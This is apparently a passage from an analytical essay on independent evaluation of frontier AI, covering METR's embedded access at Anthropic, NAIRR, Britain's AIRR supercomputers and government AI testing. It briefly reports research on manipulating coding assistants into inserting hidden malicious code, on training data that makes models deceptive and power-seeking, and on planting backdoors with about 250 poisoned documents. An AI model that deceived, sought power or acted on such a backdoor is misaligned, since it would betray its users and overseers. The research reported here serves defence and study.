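
METR had done this kind of work before. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside those companies.

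A review from October 2026 shows how much unpublished information can matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of a report that Anthropic had issued in August. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

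Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because of examples that the company had withheld from the public version. A university could have spent millions of dollars on GPUs without discovering this. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication.

Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced that six METR employees would get much closer access. They have company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners in big banks. The company gave up its veto over METR's publications, but it can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data or details of a model's design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, according to Dmytro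 Sizov's report for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

METR published the first results on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. The companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors.

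So METR saw more than before, but its readers had to take more on trust. That is a poor fit for academics, who normally publish their evidence so that others can check it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges wrote this in September, when Anthropic had promised the arrangement but not yet announced its terms. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

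The October review is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic despite those ties, and giving up the veto also helps. But the announced terms don't address the point about authority, since Anthropic could presumably dismiss METR after a bad report, which a bank cannot do to its examiners.

### Is compute still the obstacle?

Compute is no longer the main obstacle to most measurement of companies' models, and it may never have been. API studies mostly need staff, stable model versions and permission, and work inside a company needs even more permission. Compute matters most to researchers at poorer universities who want to run large open models, to anyone testing agents on very long tasks, and to people who train models to improve the tests. Those are good uses for a public cluster, though far smaller than training a rival to the frontier models. Clark also passed on Steinhardt's explanation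 that people are scarce because measurement is less glamorous than making models more capable and takes an unusual mix of technical skill and "governance sensibility".

### A company that asks for tests

One objection is that a company that asks for public testing can influence what is tested. Anthropic chose the agency, suggested the tasks and proposed a voluntary testbed. Clark told the Senate that Anthropic tried to use every outside test it could find and could not get enough of them, so public money spent on tests would also save the company some of its own. Good results also help sell models, and Clark reported in *Import AI 446* that Anthropic's models led the rankings on ForesightSafety Bench, a large Chinese safety test.

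Clark admitted to VentureBeat in April 2023 that it was "a little weird" for a company like his to make such a request, and he took that as a sign of how urgent the problem was. His better argument was that if Congress did not fund NIST properly, companies would drive more of the measurement themselves, since they were already paying for it.

This is a good reply to anyone who would rather leave NIST's budget alone, since Anthropic has more control over tests it runs itself than over tests run by a government agency. It does not settle whether the agency would choose the right tests, or whether companies would offer testing as a substitute for binding rules. Whittlestone and Clark had themselves presented measurement as a lighter intervention than regulation.

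As part of its later lobbying, Anthropic drafted a bill, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (October 2026) considered it stronger than a rival bill in some respects and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

The best protection is for officials to set the objectives and keep control of the tools, as in the 2021 paper. Anthropic could then suggest tests like anyone else, and NIST could ignore them. By that standard, the NIST request is less worrying than the arrangement with METR, in which Anthropic chose its own evaluator.

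## What governments have funded since, and who uses it

The United States has built its national research resource mostly from existing resources, such as federal supercomputers and computing time that companies donated. Britain bought new machines and spent most of its first £250 million on one large one. That brought Britain closer than the United States to the 100,000-GPU cluster that Anthropic proposed in 2022, but neither country has come near that size.

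### NAIRR after the pilot

The National Science Foundation (NSF) opened the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and a group of private partners, who contributed computing time, models and software instead of money. According to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the pilot reached over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), written for the San Diego Supercomputer Center, puts that number at about 900 after two and a half years. NSF counts over 800 research projects.

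Congress moved more slowly. In July 2023, members of both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would write NAIRR into law. A committee in each chamber approved it in 2024, but neither chamber held a floor vote, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced it again in the House that March. Without waiting for the bill to pass, NSF invited bids for an operations centre in September 2025, citing a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

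The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. Its permanence is not guaranteed, because under NSF's terms the centre's continued funding depends on NAIRR's priorities, the centre's performance and the money available. The CREATE AI Act would give NAIRR a firmer legal basis, but Congress would still have to approve the funding.

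### What $35 million pays for

On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it and the Texas Advanced Computing Center had won the contest to run the operations centre. NSF is paying $35 million over five years. The staff will build a single web portal, train and support users, connect the data and models that different providers offer, and gradually take over work from the pilot. NSF wrote in its call for bids that the centre "will NOT be funded to acquire or operate the physical hardware" that researchers use for their projects.

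The new centre's $7 million a year is therefore more fairly compared with the part of the NAIRR Task Force's budget that was not for resources. That part came to $350 million over six years, or about $58 million a year, so the centre gets roughly an eighth of what the Task Force wanted for similar work. The real shortfall is somewhat smaller, because other teams with their own funding still run parts of the pilot. The $1.33 billion a year in Anthropic's plan would be a misleading comparison, because it was the price of a cluster.

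The compute itself is harder to price because it comes from so many providers, but two donations give an idea of the scale. Voltage Park, a cloud company, promised one million hours on H100 GPUs, according to NSF. At about $3 an hour, that is worth $3 million, and Anthropic's proposed cluster could have supplied that many GPU-hours in ten hours. Microsoft offered $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, enough at the same price for less than three days of the cluster's time. The federal supercomputers add to this, but they also have other users.

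On 4 August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, in which state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists will work together to give researchers more computing power and train technical staff. If NSF spent all the money on GPUs at the price in Anthropic's plan, it could run 2,500 of them for three years, though its partners may add more. The GPUs would be spread across several regions. This is a reasonable way to reach students and small research groups, and it is close to what the City Journal writer wanted NAIRR to concentrate on, but it would not support an experiment that needs thousands of chips in one place.

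### Britain's supercomputers

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, which has 1,024 Intel GPUs. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith, beside Isambard-AI. As recently as July 2024, Isambard-AI was still under construction and early users of Dawn shared about 400 chips, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

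Each GH200 contains an H100-generation GPU, so Isambard-AI has about as much computing power as 16,000 of the older A100s. That is a sixth of the cluster Anthropic proposed and more than half of the share it wanted to reserve for industry-scale projects.

In November 2026 the government published an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics of AIRR's construction and first months of operation. London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure. In its survey of users, the vast majority said the benefits outweighed the time and resources they had spent getting access, and about two fifths said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that 43 universities were responsible for 414 projects.

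People given free supercomputer time are likely to be pleased with it, and a survey of users leaves out rejected applicants. The results also suit a programme meant to help the economy, but a count of new products cannot show whether anyone discovered something about frontier models that their developers had missed or not disclosed.

London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period it studied, but that demand was getting close to the limit. One reason is Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund that also gives start-ups time on the machines, so universities now have to compete with companies for it. Every call for access to Isambard-AI has drawn more requests than could be granted, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Both findings can be true, since a panel may turn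 applicants away while some chips sit idle.

Salmon also describes a forecast by another consultancy, Technopolis, that British demand for AI compute will rise from between 33 and 40 billion GPU-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The starting figure is hard to believe because it would require about four million H100s running constantly, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of Google DeepMind. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of demand. That would be at least five billion GPU-hours a year, but Isambard-AI can supply 48 million at most. The two figures may measure different things, but in any case the oversubscribed calls are better evidence of a shortage.

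In its *UK Compute Roadmap*, the UK government promised over £1 billion to make AIRR twenty times as large by 2030, which is growth of about 80% a year over five years. That compares well with the flat budget Anthropic proposed, but the leading companies' spending on compute is growing much faster. In one year, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

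### Who uses the machines

NSF's announcements, the University of Bristol's anniversary reports and Salmon's article give totals for projects or users, but don't show how many projects test or study advanced AI models and how many use AI as a tool for other sciences. Without that breakdown, one can't judge whether these programmes have provided what Clark argued for.

MeriTalk reported in 2024 that the pilot's first call was for projects on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". But according to CDO Magazine, the first 35 winners included people mapping permafrost, identifying farm pests and building models for aquatic science, as well as people working on the safety of language models.

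NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* features five projects, three of which study AI. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code while their output looked normal. Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric is meant to let researchers examine the computations inside large language models. Cornell researchers built KnotGym, a simulation in which models tie and untie ropes, and found that performance fell as the knots became more complex. The other two projects use AI to identify pests and to plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer.

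The British examples lean more towards applications. Of the ten in the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, two concern AI security and a third is an attempt to build language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. Most of the others use AI for tasks such as diagnosing dementia, mapping air pollution and detecting illness in cows. Press offices tend to pick varied examples, though, so neither set is good evidence of the overall proportions. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the Bristol centre, said on the podcast Node to Node that most users come from AI research and development, many of them in small companies. These users are not necessarily evaluating AI systems built by others.

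The closest available estimate covers grants rather than computing time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* examined a random sample of the proposals that NSF's computer science directorate funded between 2018 and 2022. It estimated that 10 to 15% of annual AI funding went to trustworthy AI, which included privacy and fairness as well as work on how models function and when they fail. If the same proportion held for NAIRR, 90 to 135 of the 900 teams would be working on trustworthy AI. This is only a guess, and many of those teams would be studying models far smaller than the frontier ones.

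The two Bristol security projects are better evidence for Clark's case than any of these proportions. Geodesic Research, working with the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether stories about AI behaving badly make a model do the same. The team wrote fake news stories, research articles and fiction that showed AI in a good or bad light, and trained language models from scratch on data containing them. Models trained on the bad examples were more likely to deceive and seek power. The good examples had a strong opposite effect, even when they made up just 0.1% of the data. OpenAI later used Geodesic's datasets in its own experiments.

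In the other project, the institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to find out how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker can later trigger. About 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes, although researchers had assumed that a larger model would need proportionally more.

Both experiments required control over the models' training data, so nobody could have done them through an API or by downloading a finished model. This is a good argument for public compute, and the cheap studies of GPT-3 do not weaken it. But the projects are less independent than Clark's case requires, because a government institute took part in both and an AI company in one. They also produced general knowledge about how models learn rather than a check on any particular product.

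The awards vary widely in size. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a call from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months through its entry-level route. That is equivalent to running fewer than five GPUs continuously. The team building models for British languages has used over half a million GPU-hours, worth about $1.5 million at $3 an hour. Prima Mente, a company working on dementia, received a million GPU-hours.

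Even that million GPU-hours is only about 2% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. A quarter of the machine for a year would give one team about 12 million GPU-hours, worth about $36 million, which is not far below Clark's lower estimate of the cost of a frontier training run in 2022 and 2023. If a panel allocated that much, academics could attempt something close to the frontier of three years ago on a machine Britain already owns.

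### Dependence on the companies

AI Now and Data & Society, two American research institutes often critical of the technology industry, opposed the early plans for NAIRR. In *Democratize AI?* (2021), they argued that a shared resource would probably rely on infrastructure from the largest technology companies. It would give researchers more computing, but it would also entrench those companies' power by bringing them customers and influence over the researchers supposed to examine them.

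The NAIRR pilot's partners include Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, so several donors sell models that a NAIRR user might want to test. A donor can also stop giving, and the operations centre has no money to buy replacement chips.

However, the pilot's first 35 projects all ran on publicly funded systems rather than donated computers, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. NSF supported 27 of them and the Department of Energy supported eight. As applied to computing power, the objection was therefore too strong in 2024, though it becomes more serious as NAIRR takes in more donated cloud time.

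Britain depends on companies in a different way. AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia are all partners in AIRR. A manufacturer can charge more for its next chip, but it can't take back one it has sold or veto the research someone does on it. Alam (2026) also lists commercial cloud providers as part of AIRR, so Britain still has some of the American problem. Owning the hardware also doesn't give researchers access to closed models such as Claude.

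Public funding also makes researchers dependent on their funder. NSF cancelled many grants from April 2025 after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, and Government Executive reports that some were for work on deepfake detection and other AI topics. A team that has just lost the money for its salaries can do little with free GPU-hours. Using a mix of public machines, several donors and private grants is probably safer than relying on any one of them.

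### Government testers and hired auditors

Government testing of AI models has developed separately from government funding for computing power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit within NIST that tests AI models, is the closest American equivalent to what Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, less than the $15 million increase Anthropic had requested for NIST's AI work. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI made further agreements with developers in May 2026.

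Testing before release has an advantage over most academic work because a company can still fix or delay a model if officials find something dangerous. Officials may also know about threats that they cannot discuss with a university. But academics choose their own questions and normally publish enough for others to repeat the work, while CAISI answers to an administration that wants American AI to win. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that judged models from the Chinese company DeepSeek worse than American ones on performance, cost and security. That judgment may well have been right, and because DeepSeek's weights are open, a university with about 16 suitable GPUs could rerun much of the testing of DeepSeek's models. This would be a small and useful job for NAIRR.

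In the newest arrangement, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors could see records that no academic can obtain through an API. But the companies will choose and pay them, as they do their financial auditors, which gives an auditor that wants to keep a client a reason to be lenient. The deadline for hiring them also falls a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027.
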